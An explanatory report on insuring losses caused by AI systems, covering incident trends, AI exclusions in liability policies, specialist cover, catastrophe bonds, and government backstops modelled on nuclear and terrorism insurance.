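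One study finds that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025, as incidents grew to 3.8 times their 2023 level and use grew to 19 times. The incident figure averages the growth of four series: press reports of AI failures, lawsuits, and safety figures published by OpenAI and by Anthropic. The use figure averages growth in the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent, text processed and companies' spending on AI models, with spending counted double.

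Leaving out any single series still gives a fall of between 69 and 89 percent. But the comparison covers only three years, lacks 2023 figures for some series, and mixes actual harm with misuse that the companies prevented. When Trout and colleagues compared OpenAI's safety figures with the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the ratio fell by only about 12 percent from 2024 to 2025. They describe the evidence as too noisy for strong conclusions.

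Even if the 80 percent is right, insurers have to pay for every incident, and the number of incidents almost quadrupled. The evidence that the largest losses are growing is mainly examples, such as a solar company's lawsuit claiming that false statements by Google's AI search cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The index has no data on the size of losses, so it can't show whether the tail is getting fatter.

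Trout and colleagues think companies could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. They would share incident data, model possible catastrophes, agree on safety standards and contract terms, and regularly test customers' AI agents. Customers with better safeguards would pay less.

Some evidence suggests that such efforts prevent harm. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their insurers began to study past claims together, and insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who followed the resulting advice. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better monitoring equipment also spread over that period. Trout and colleagues acknowledge, however, that scholars generally doubt whether cybersecurity insurers have made their customers more secure.

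### The cover on sale today

Most insurance against AI agents' mistakes is unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers never priced this risk, and many are now excluding it from their policies.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard contracts for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such filings. An exclusion protects the insurer but makes the customer more likely to be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages it owes. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re, which insures other insurers,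 expects customers to buy back the cover they have lost.

Specialist insurers have started to sell such cover, with limits of up to $50 million, about a ninth of what Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes. Insurers also commonly exclude failures of the underlying model when another company supplies it. This keeps premiums affordable because it removes the loss that could hit every customer at once. A company can therefore insure more easily against its own agent's mistakes than against a failure of the shared model, which it has the least control over.

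Even when a policy covers AI, the amount the insurer owes can be uncertain. Suppose a policy pays up to $5 million per event and $50 million per year, and one bad dataset causes a hundred losses of $1 million each. The insurer pays $5 million if a court treats the losses as one event, and $50 million, the annual limit, if it treats them as a hundred. After September 11, 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

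Insurance against cyberattacks, a much older market, still covers only a small part of the damage. Trout and colleagues put annual premiums at $16 billion worldwide, total cyber losses in the tens of trillions, and the insured share at 1 to 10 percent. These figures can't all be right, because even 1 percent of $10 trillion is $100 billion, far more than the premiums collected, but all of them imply a large gap between losses and coverage.

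### When governments insure the rest

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters that cost less than $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. Catastrophe bonds could cover some of the rest. Their buyers earn high interest but lose their investment if a specified disaster happens. The issuer holds the full amount in advance, which makes the cover reliable but expensive. Such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover for cyber risks.

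AI developers could also insure each other through a company they own together, as American nuclear operators do. Each member would then have a reason to watch the others. But the AI industry has few large developers, and one disaster could scare customers away from all of them just when they had to pay its claims.

Only a government has enough money to cover losses above these layers. The United States already supports two private insurance markets against extreme losses, one for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act and one for terrorism under a 2002 law.

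| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Private insurance pays about $500 million | Each insurer pays losses up to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance covered |
| Second layer | All reactor operators together pay about $13 billion | The government pays 80 percent of further losses and the insurer 20 percent, if the industry's losses exceed $200 million |
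| Beyond that | Congress decides on further compensation | Above $100 billion a year, neither has to pay |

Under the terrorism program, an insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The government would pay the other $800 million. If the nuclear regime applied to AI, it would leave far more to the government. After a $100 billion disaster, the industry would pay $13.5 billion and Congress would have to decide how to handle the other $86.5 billion.

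*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar regime for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable up to a fixed limit and would have to buy insurance. Victims could sue only these developers, not other companies in the supply chain. Insurers would then know who has to pay and how much, which would make cover easier to price.

The main objection is that protecting companies from the largest losses weakens their incentive to prevent them. If the nuclear limits applied in the trillion-dollar example, the whole industry would expect to pay only 0.001 × $13.5 billion = $13.5 million of society's $1 billion expected loss. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program simply a subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. They view the nuclear regime more favorably, and it has earned the government a little money.

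A government could restore the incentive by charging for its layer in advance. In the example, the fair charge for the remaining $986.5 billion would be about $987 million a year. The company would have to pay this whether or not a disaster happened, but could lower it by making its system safer. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* recommends this over Weil's punitive damages because it would cause less litigation and companies would see more clearly which risks to reduce.

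This depends on the government estimating the risk accurately. An official who put the chance of disaster at 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent would charge $99 million, and decades could pass before anyone noticed the mistake. Developers would also have a strong reason to argue for the lower figure.

But refusing to create a backstop wouldn't necessarily make companies more careful. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly promise to leave victims and vital industries without help after a disaster. Taxpayers therefore already carry much of the risk without being paid for it. An explicit backstop would at least let the government charge a premium and require safety measures.

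It could also prevent some of the indirect damage. After the September 11 attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which stopped large construction projects and grounded aircraft until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in output over five years if it caused insurers, customers and investors to pull back in a similar way.

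### Losses that no scheme can compensate

Insurance moves money from people who escaped a loss to people who suffered it. It can replace a ruined company's records or support a dead person's family, but it can't compensate the person who died. It also stops working when almost everyone suffers at once. Trout and colleagues put the health-related losses from Covid-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion, about a third of a year's output. To compensate people for such a loss, the government would have to tax or borrow from many of the same people. If the whole world's output collapsed, there would be no unaffected country to borrow from.

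After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* notes that governments are also judgment-proof against such risks. Trout and colleagues hope that insuring smaller disasters with the same causes would still make extinction less likely, because insurers would press developers to remove those causes. Like Weil's punitive damages, this approach depends on the worst failures sharing their causes with smaller ones that happen first.
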